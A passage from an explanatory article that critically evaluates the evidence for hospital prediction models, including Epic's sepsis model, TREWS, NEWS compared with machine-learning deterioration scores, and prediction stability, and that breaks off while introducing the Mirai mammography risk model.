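Version 1, which Epic released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression, the same general kind of model as EuroSCORE. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is simple enough that anyone with the list of weights could follow the calculation, but it was a black box to outsiders because Epic owned the formula and did not publish it.

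Epic disputed that description, telling Fierce Healthcare that administrators at its customers could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that customers could read the model's accuracy figures on a company website. But only customers had this access, so a researcher without access to a customer's system could not build a public calculator like the one Ewen Harrison built for the British liver score. The Michigan researchers who tested the model complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" behind such products.

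### The Michigan test

The researchers applied version 1 of the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The researchers defined sepsis with criteria close to those that American health agencies use, and excluded alerts that came too late to be a warning. The model's c-statistic was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

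The hospital used an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, and the model missed the other 1,709 septic patients (67%). Most of the septic patients it flagged had already received timely antibiotics. The remaining 183 had not, so the model gave about one useful warning for every 38 patients flagged.

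Epic replied that the threshold was low and suited a team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. Changing the threshold also would not improve the c-statistic, which measures performance across all thresholds.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics.

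### Results at other hospitals

Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 of the model at nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient visits. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One likely reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

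*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours, and the alerts caught 14.7% of those cases. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raises the positive predictive value to 31%, but that figure includes patients who were septic before the alert appeared. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

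Version 1's c-statistic has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across the published tests (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Differences between hospitals explain only part of this range. According to the summary by Dutta and colleagues, the 0.83 comes from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, and the 0.47 from one that counted only predictions made before treatment began. The second method comes much closer to testing what a doctor needs from an early warning.

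### Warning doctors of what they already suspect

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order could raise the score and trigger an alert about a problem the doctor had already spotted.

An invented example shows how good this can look in a test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors have already ordered antibiotics for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A model that only checks for an antibiotic order would flag 80% of the septic patients and 10% of the others, which gives a c-statistic of 0.85. But doctors would learn nothing from it. A warning could help only the patients without an order, and the model gives all of them the same score, so its c-statistic among them is 0.5. Epic's definition of onset made the problem worse, because the model was trained to predict when a clinician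 acted.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of version 1's accuracy came from such clues. The model's c-statistic was 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that some of the data the model relies on reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the cases left after excluding patients whom doctors have already noticed are harder, and any model would do worse on them.

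As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the records reflected what doctors did as well as how ill the patients were. A readable formula helps only if someone checks it for this kind of problem. Epic says that its customers' administrators could see the sepsis model's inputs, which included antibiotics, yet hundreds of hospitals used it.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients before switching it on. The largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers chose the alert threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

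| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| c-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity (share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert) | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
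| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had c-statistics of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The comparison somewhat favored version 2, because the hospitals had tuned it locally and Epic had trained it on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used. Version 2 was also sending alerts, while version 1 ran silently. If an alert led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert was then more likely to be counted as correct. This effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the switch to version 2.

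The new version also depends less on doctors' suspicion of sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis), the c-statistics fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues, who tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, also report no significant drop in performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. However, their c-statistic fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first lactate order. The model's precision rose in the same analysis, which suggests that the analysis covered a sicker group of patients, who are harder to rank.

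The figures from the four systems omit two groups of sepsis cases, which limits what a hospital can learn from them. The researchers excluded patients who became septic in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the 60% sensitivity there amounts to about 42% of all cases. The definition of sepsis also requires that a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics at some point, so cases that doctors missed entirely did not count, although a warning would have been most useful for those patients.

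Version 2 is much more complex than version 1, but researchers have still tested it at several health systems. They could do so because their own hospitals were Epic customers, and this access mattered more than the model's complexity. In 2021, an editorial published alongside the Michigan study had warned that more complex models might present "insurmountable barriers" to local testing.

### Why most alerts are false

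Even the best of the four sites had about three false alarms for every correct alert. This follows from how rare sepsis is. The positive predictive value depends on the share of patients with sepsis (the prevalence) as well as on the model:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 - specificity) × (1 - prevalence))

Among 10,000 patients at Michigan, about 410 would have sepsis, and the model would flag 60% of them, or 246. It would also wrongly flag 17% of the 9,590 patients without sepsis, or about 1,630, so 13% of the 1,876 flagged patients would have sepsis. At MetroHealth, the model would wrongly flag only about 4% of patients without sepsis, or about 400, but just 180 of 10,000 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 108 of them.

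Oregon had the third-best c-statistic but the highest positive predictive value, because sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth. For half of MetroHealth's alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model could flag no more than about 1.1% of patients without sepsis.

Checking four or five patients to find one case may well be acceptable for a disease this deadly, if a nurse can do each check in a few minutes. That ratio would be a poor basis for giving all of them antibiotics. But these figures count each patient once, while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. Wong and colleagues also checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of each high score. By that measure, staff would have had to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

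Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system in Massachusetts, and measured its accuracy both by patient and by prediction. The c-statistic was 0.86 when they counted by patient, with six false alerts for every true one. It fell to 0.62 when they counted by prediction, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by patient, the usual method, compares a septic patient's highest score from the hours before onset with the highest score from another patient's entire stay. A doctor can't make that comparison, because nobody knows in advance when sepsis will begin.

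After a patient's first alert, many hospitals mute further alerts for that patient for several hours. When the Tufts researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the c-statistic fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct.

The 0.62 may be unusually low. At Mass General Brigham, the c-statistic calculated per prediction was 0.84. Local training of that model is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two hospital groups' per-patient results were much closer (0.89 and 0.86). The Tufts researchers also calculated the c-statistic separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which removes any gain in the score from sepsis being most common early in a stay.

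### What counts as sepsis

No single test can tell whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to choose a definition. To measure how much the choice matters, Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the model silently on 198,494 visits and checked the same scores against three common definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
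| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model and the patients were the same in each row, yet the c-statistics differ by 0.09, almost as much as they did between the four health systems. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the new model with the whole improvement from version 1's 0.63 at Michigan in 2021 to version 2's 0.82 there in 2026, because the earlier study defined sepsis differently. The direct comparison by Wong and colleagues is much better evidence of how the two versions compare.

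The definition of sepsis also affects what counts as an early warning. The developers of version 2 trained it on Sepsis-3, which combines a suspected infection with signs of failing organs. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, the median warning from version 2 came 1.9 hours before that point. A warning can therefore come before a patient meets the model's definition of sepsis and still be later than many doctors would like. However, deciding on antibiotics is harder when treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain than when reading a case.

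### A different model in each hospital

Unlike an Apgar score, which is based on the same five observations everywhere, a score of 30 from version 2 means different things at different hospitals. The threshold that catches 60% of cases is below 15 at Michigan and above 30 at Emory. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for hospitals evaluating the model. At that setting, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while Emory would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms.

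Hospitals differ in more than the threshold they use, because tuning changes the model itself. At Mass General Brigham, Epic supplied the list of inputs and the training settings, and the hospitals trained the trees on about 250,000 of their own visits. Emory's results are therefore good evidence that Epic's method can work, but they do not test the model another hospital gets by using that method, because its training data reflect different patients, laboratory practices and record-keeping. If the hospital retrains the model a few years later, part of its own earlier evidence about the model's performance no longer applies either, which is a reason to test the model locally after each training.

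How much tuning helps is unclear. All four systems in the large study had tuned the model, and the untuned model at Tufts had a c-statistic within their range. Tuning may matter most at hospitals with unusual patients, but a small hospital may not have enough sepsis cases to train on, or staff who can check the result.

Many hospitals had not changed versions. In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2, so the worse version had more users. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, almost three years after version 2 came out.

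### TREWS

Researchers have mostly tested whether the Epic model's predictions are right. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that it improves survival. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alerts. The study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis cases through billing codes. If staff who are watching for sepsis record more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases will fall even if the alerts prevent no deaths.

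Researchers at Johns Hopkins University ran a larger study of how doctors responded to sepsis warnings. Their machine learning model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours were 18% less likely to die in hospital than those whose alert was not, after adjustment for how ill they were. Among patients whom the system had also marked as high risk, mortality was 4.5 percentage points lower for those with a promptly confirmed alert, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

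This is better evidence than a c-statistic, because it concerns deaths and the researchers collected it while doctors were using the system. But every patient in the comparison had an alert, and nobody assigned the quick responses at random. Suppose the alert has no effect. On well-staffed wards, 10% of septic patients die and staff confirm 80% of alerts in time. On short-staffed wards, 15% die and staff confirm 40% in time. With 1,000 patients on each kind of ward, 140 of the 1,200 patients with a quick response die (11.7%), compared with 110 of the other 800 (13.8%). A useless alert would appear to reduce the death rate by 15%, and adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove the difference.

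The study could instead understate the benefit if staff respond fastest to the patients who look worst and the adjustment does not fully account for this. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. Suchi Saria, who led the development of TREWS, is on the Johns Hopkins faculty and is the company's chief executive, according to NEJM AI's *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*.

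The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared the commercial version on 30 April 2026 (FDA, 2026). This type of clearance means the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The earlier device, Sepsis ImmunoScore, also uses machine learning, but only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. TREWS monitors all adult inpatients and emergency patients, with a few exceptions.

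For the FDA clearance, Bayesian Health tested TREWS on 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals. Doctors reviewed every case that a computer check had not ruled out. TREWS flagged 185 of the 233 patients with sepsis, or 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). The company missed its target of a lower confidence limit above 80% but met the matching target for patients without sepsis, and the FDA accepted the evidence as a whole. About 19% of flagged patients had a correct flag, and 11.7% of all flags were correct. As with Epic's model, most flags were false because sepsis is rare.

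A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. The test therefore does not establish how much warning doctors would get, and it can't confirm the company's claim, reported by CIDRAP, that TREWS can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. The 115 inputs to TREWS include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, which could reveal a doctor's suspicion just as antibiotic orders did in version 1 of Epic's model. The 2022 study partly avoided this problem by including only patients flagged before they received antibiotics.

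The clearance comes with a plan for Bayesian Health to keep monitoring the system's accuracy in use, investigate any decline and report its performance to users. On 2 September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, had approved an additional payment for the device, which gives hospitals a financial reason to adopt it. If some hospitals introduced it ward by ward in a random order, researchers could make the comparison that the 2022 study lacked.

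## Warning of deterioration on hospital wards: NEWS against machine learning

Hospitals also use early warning scores to detect deterioration in ward patients from any cause, not just sepsis, so that staff can step in before a patient needs intensive care or dies. British nurses calculate a simple points score called NEWS, while many American hospitals run machine learning models inside their electronic records. In a large comparison published in 2024, one of these models ranked patients by risk much better than NEWS, but two others, including one from Epic, did no better.

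*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) traces early warning scores to a 1990 study of patients whose hearts stopped in hospital. The study found that 84% of them had shown visible signs of getting worse in the previous eight hours. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) followed in 2001. Britain's Royal College of Physicians introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 and a revised version, NEWS2, in 2017.

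### How NEWS works

A nurse checks six vital signs, notes whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen, and adds up the points. These are the NEWS2 points for most patients:

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
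| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

An alert patient on no extra oxygen might breathe 21 times a minute (2 points) and have an oxygen saturation of 95% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 110 (1), a pulse of 111 (2) and a temperature of 38.1 °C (1). None of these is alarming by itself, but they add up to 7. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency response and continuous monitoring.

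Accounts differ on where the points came from. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, write that NEWS2 rests on expert opinion, while *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* describes NEWS's thresholds as evidence-based. Both are partly right, because the college's working party started from an earlier score, ViEWS, which researchers had tuned on hospital records, and then adjusted it by judgement. NEWS2 added a second oxygen scale for people with certain lung diseases, for whom too much oxygen is dangerous.

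Before NEWS, British hospitals used many different charts, and the college wanted one scale that staff would recognise wherever they worked. Hospitals across NHS England now use NEWS2 for adults. But it doesn't include age, frailty or blood tests, and it applies the same normal values to everyone. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a patient who always breathes fast will score highly at every check without getting worse. The score also leaves out trends, so a pulse of 100 scores one point whether it has been steady for days or was 70 four hours ago.

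### The Yale comparison

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health system between 2019 and 2023. They judged each score by how well it predicted death on the ward or transfer from the ward to intensive care within the next 24 hours. One of these events occurred at some point in 4.6% of stays.

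Three of the scores were public (MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2) and three were proprietary. eCART, sold by AgileMD, uses boosted trees with 97 inputs. The Rothman Index is a statistical composite of data from the patient's record. According to The Hospitalist, the Epic Deterioration Index is an ordinal logistic regression, which models outcomes that have an order.

To compare false alarms fairly, the researchers set each score's threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5 as closely as possible. A NEWS of 5 caught about half of the cases. Dividing 1 by the positive predictive value gives the number of alerts staff must check to find one true case.

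| Score | c-statistic | Positive predictive value | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | about 6 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | about 11 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | about 11 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | about 14 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | about 16 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | about 12 |

The last column makes MEWS look better than it is, because the closest MEWS threshold caught only 44% of cases. eCART had the highest c-statistic at all seven hospitals, and NEWS beat Epic's index at all seven. NEWS and the Rothman Index performed about equally well. Each was ahead at three hospitals, and they tied at the seventh.

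These figures count single readings. Over whole stays, Epic's index flagged 121,471 patients and caught 13,685 of those who deteriorated, or 8.9 flagged patients for each one caught. The ratio was 8.2 for NEWS and 5.3 for eCART. eCART keeps a clear lead, but the gap between NEWS and Epic's index nearly closes. This may be because Epic's index stays high for longer in the same patients, which adds false-positive readings without adding many new patients.

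At a higher threshold, matched to a NEWS of 7, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for Epic's index and 0 for the Rothman Index. The last two had short times mostly because they missed more cases, and the researchers counted every missed case as zero hours of warning. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the cases at that threshold, so its median had to be zero however early its correct alerts came.

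### Who did the testing

Edelson owns part of AgileMD, and both Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from a patent on eCART. They also calculated eCART afterwards from stored records, which staff may have corrected by then, whereas Epic's index and the Rothman Index had run live. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) found that eCART's c-statistic was 0.825 from stored records and 0.817 live. That difference of 0.008 is too small to explain eCART's lead of 0.087 over Epic's index, but it could account for part of NEWS's lead of 0.021 over the same index, because NEWS was also calculated afterwards.

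Staff at some of the hospitals also received alerts on their phones. A correct alert can look false if staff treat the patient in time to prevent the deterioration it predicted. Results were similar at the hospitals without phone alerts, so this probably had little effect.

Churpek and colleagues also tested eCART on 1.77 million stays at 21 hospitals in four states, none of which had supplied its training data. Its c-statistic was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS, and was similar in a further 205,946 stays scored live. eCART underestimated the risk at the highest scores. This is strong evidence, but it comes from eCART's developers, and some of the patients may also be in the Yale comparison.

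Two newer studies by other groups tested different models against NEWS. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises one of them, which used boosted trees to predict death within 24 hours across 2.08 million stays at 15 Danish hospitals. The trees used blood tests and medical history as well as vital signs, yet they correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS. Among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, the gain was 78.1 per 10,000. Yesil calls the overall benefit negligible, but over 2.08 million stays, 1.9 per 10,000 comes to nearly 400 patients. That gain would be well worth having if doctors could save many of them, but the study used old records and could not test whether they could.

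In the other study, Joshi and colleagues built a model for a hospital in Wigan, in northwest England. In a live test on 2,625 patients, 60% of the model's most urgent alerts were correct, compared with 16% for a NEWS2 of 7 or more. But those alerts detected only 14% of cases, while NEWS2 detected 38%. A fairer comparison is between the model's second level of alert, which detected 20% of cases, and a NEWS2 of 9 or more, which detected 18%. At those levels, 45% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 23% for NEWS2. This is still a large gain, but it is based on only 86 patients who deteriorated, and the model's 45% fell to 29% when the researchers extended the test to September 2025.

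### What made eCART better

In the Yale results, boosted trees clearly performed best. A regression and a statistical composite did no better than NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, even though both used far more data. The results therefore do not show that machine learning beats simple scores, or the reverse. Secrecy doesn't explain the differences, since all three computer-based scores are proprietary. Regulatory approval doesn't explain them either. By 2024 the FDA had cleared both eCART and the Rothman Index, but only eCART beat NEWS.

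The inputs probably matter as much as the method. Two of eCART's most heavily weighted inputs are the fastest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, and Edelson and colleagues note that none of the other five scores includes them. An earlier eCART, a logistic regression, had a c-statistic of 0.775 at the 21 hospitals, barely above that of NEWS. The current version added boosted trees, trends and newer data at the same time, so its developers can't tell how much each contributed. NEWS could also include a point for falling blood pressure without any machine learning.

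The Wigan results are also a reason not to judge models by their method. Joshi and colleagues first tried a random forest and boosted trees, which did worse than NEWS2 on their data. They kept a Cox regression, a decades-old method for predicting the time to an event, and gave it recent highs, lows and trends as inputs.

It isn't settled whether NEWS or Epic's index predicts deterioration better. Epic's index appeared to do better in studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. The Vanderbilt researchers included in their outcome calls to the rapid response team, a group of intensive care staff who come to the ward when a patient is getting worse. Epic built its index to predict such calls, along with transfers, cardiac arrests and deaths, so their outcome was closer to what the index was designed to predict. But, as with Epic's sepsis alerts, staff who saw a high index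 may have acted on it, making it look correct.

Hospitals chose Epic's index without much of this evidence. Edelson and colleagues call it the most widely available score of its kind. They report that Epic has never published the index's development study in a peer-reviewed journal, and that the company gives hospitals incentives to use its algorithms.

### Do the alerts save lives?

Hospitals adopted NEWS because it predicted well and gave them a common scale. There is much less evidence on whether it saves lives. NEJM Journal Watch describes the results of electronic warning systems based on vital signs, blood tests and similar measurements as mixed. English hospitals can now add little evidence because nearly all of them use NEWS2, leaving no comparison group.

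Kaiser Permanente had a comparison group when it introduced its own alert system, a logistic regression model called Advance Alert Monitor, because its hospitals in northern California switched the system on one after another. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who triggered an alert with those who reached the same level of risk while the system was still off. After adjustment, mortality within 30 days was 16% lower among patients with alerts (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

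The staggered start helps separate the system's effect from a general improvement in care, which would also have reached hospitals still waiting for the system. But the order was not random, and hospitals may have improved in other ways around the time they joined. Edelson and colleagues also note that the study did not show any change in the process of care that would explain the lower mortality.

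A study at several hospitals found lower mortality among high-risk patients after the hospitals introduced eCART. Staff also checked vital signs more often and transferred more patients to intensive care, and did so earlier. These changes in care make it more plausible that the alerts helped, though other changes over the same period could still have lowered mortality. The study tested an earlier version of eCART. The current version has the best c-statistic, but Churpek and colleagues say its effect on patient care still needs study.

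Two different kinds of study have measured patient outcomes with Epic's index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) analysed 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where a score of 65 triggered an alert. The researchers compared patients just above 65 with patients just below it, who should be nearly as ill. Scoring above the threshold was associated with a 10.4 percentage point reduction in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

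This design, called regression discontinuity, accounts well for differences between patients, but its results apply only to those close to the threshold. The outcome is also hard to interpret. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside, the nurse may no longer need to call the rapid response team, so the measured outcome improves even if the patient does no better.

In the second study, from 2026, a score above 60 on the index automatically sent a message to the rapid response team's phones at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, from Rutgers Health, reports the results for 23,132 high-risk patients. Deaths fell from 23.1% before the automatic messages began to 18.6% afterward, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

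A before-and-after comparison can't prove the benefit of these alerts, although Pennic (2026) writes in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the study did. The fall from 23.1% to 18.6% is a drop of about 24% in the odds of death. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the drop was 18%, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill. The two groups may also have differed in ways that the records don't capture. As in the before-and-after study of Epic's sepsis alerts, closer watching may also have added milder cases to the count.

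The improvement also seems too large for the extra calls to explain alone. An 18% fall in the odds of death would take mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. There were 12.2 more stays with a call per 100 patients, so more than one in four of the extra calls would have to have saved a life. Some calls that would have happened anyway may have come earlier, and the hospitals had also trained staff and added alerts to the electronic record. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, told Rutgers Health that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The study can't separate the effects of the algorithm, the training and the alerts, or show whether NEWS with the same automatic messages would have done as well.

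The best-designed study is a trial of CONCERN, a machine learning system that uses nurses' records. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use it or not. According to NEJM Journal Watch, across about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Random assignment rules out a general improvement over time as the explanation. But assigning whole units balances differences between patients less well than assigning individual patients, and a 42% lower death rate is a large enough effect that it should be confirmed in another trial.

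UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* explains that CONCERN picks up signs that staff are worried before they can say exactly what is wrong. Using such signs was a fault in the first Epic Sepsis Model, because it warned doctors of what they already suspected. They may be useful in CONCERN, since the worry is often the nurse's and the system passes it on to others.

None of these studies randomly assigned wards to NEWS or a machine learning model, so we don't know whether better ranking of patients by risk leads to fewer deaths. If the New Jersey results hold up, they would suggest that a reliable response to alerts can matter more than better ranking, because the hospitals achieved them with an index that performed worse than NEWS at Yale.

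### One patient's score from hour to hour

A c-statistic doesn't show whether a patient's score is steady. If the predicted risk jumps from 10% to 40% and back within minutes while the patient looks the same, staff will soon stop believing it. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues measured this steadiness in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (October 2025). They took pairs of predictions for the same patient up to ten minutes apart, divided the change in the score by the time between them, and averaged the results.

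They compared "classical" models (boosted trees and a random forest) with two deep learning models, Mamba and GPT-2, and with Qwen3-32B, a language model that estimated risk from the record without training for the task. The table gives results for three of the six tasks. Lower numbers mean steadier scores.

| Model | Deterioration in the emergency department | Transfer to intensive care | Death in hospital |
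|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Random forest | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Mamba | 0.080 | 0.062 | 0.028 |
| GPT-2 | 0.018 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.156 | 1.368 | 0.304 |

Keoliya and colleagues conclude that classical models are generally steady, while deep learning models, especially language models, vary more. The language model was the least steady on all six tasks, often by a factor of ten or more. The results for deep learning were mixed, with GPT-2 steadier than the boosted trees at predicting deterioration and sepsis but less steady on the other four tasks. The researchers think the classical models benefit from using summaries of 30 measurements, which one new reading changes little. If so, a deep learning model with smoother inputs might be just as steady.

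Steadier predictions can also be less accurate. A model that gave every patient the same risk all day would score a perfect zero on this measure but be useless. One variant of GPT-2 scored close to zero on most tasks but had the worst c-statistic for death in hospital (0.71). Qwen3-32B had the best (0.86). It was a mid-sized model even in 2025, so newer language models may well be both more accurate and steadier.

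The study did not include NEWS, and simple scores can jump too. The patient with a score of 7 had five measurements just past a cut-off. If the next check finds 20 breaths a minute instead of 21, an oxygen saturation of 96%, a blood pressure of 111, a pulse of 110 and a temperature of 38.0 °C, the total falls to 1. The patient then goes from an emergency call to routine checks, although each measurement has changed no more than it might if a nurse took it twice.

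## Mirai: a black-box model tested on stored mammograms

Researchers can check a ward warning score within a day or two, but a breast cancer risk score estimates risk five years or more ahead, so testing a new one would normally take at least that long. Mirai, a deep learning model that estimates risk from a mammogram (a breast X-ray), could be tested without that wait because hospitals keep old mammograms and cancer registries record who later fell ill. Its developers published it in 2021, and by 2022 they had tested it on images from 62,185 women in five countries. Mirai is a black box only in the sense that it is too complex to follow, since its developers released both the code and the trained model.

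### Gail and Tyrer-Cuzick

The 1989 Gail model estimates a woman's risk of invasive breast cancer from her age, race, ages at first period and first birth, past breast biopsies, and how many of her mother, sisters and daughters have had the disease. The 2004 Tyrer-Cuzick model uses a fuller family history and adds weight, menopause, hormone treatment and, in newer versions, breast density (how much of the breast looks white on a mammogram).

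Doctors use these scores to decide who should consider risk-lowering drugs and who should have MRI scans as well as mammograms. Several American guidelines set the threshold for MRI at a lifetime risk of 20%. Another common definition of high risk is 1.67% over five years. *Validation of breast cancer risk models* reports that older scores gave conflicting results on whether a woman was above that five-year threshold in 2.9% to 19.7% of cases.

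The scores rank women only modestly well. In *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021) cite a British screening study with c-statistics of 0.62 for Tyrer-Cuzick and 0.59 for Gail. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* reports 0.57 and 0.52, which is close to chance. Most women who develop breast cancer have no close relative with the disease, so a questionnaire provides little information about their risk.

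### How Mirai works

Yala and colleagues trained Mirai on 210,819 mammograms from 56,786 women screened at Massachusetts General Hospital between 2009 and 2016. Hospital and registry records showed who was diagnosed with breast cancer in the next five years. In training, the computer learns which features of the breast matter without researchers specifying them. It predicts a woman's risk, compares the prediction with what happened to her, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error.

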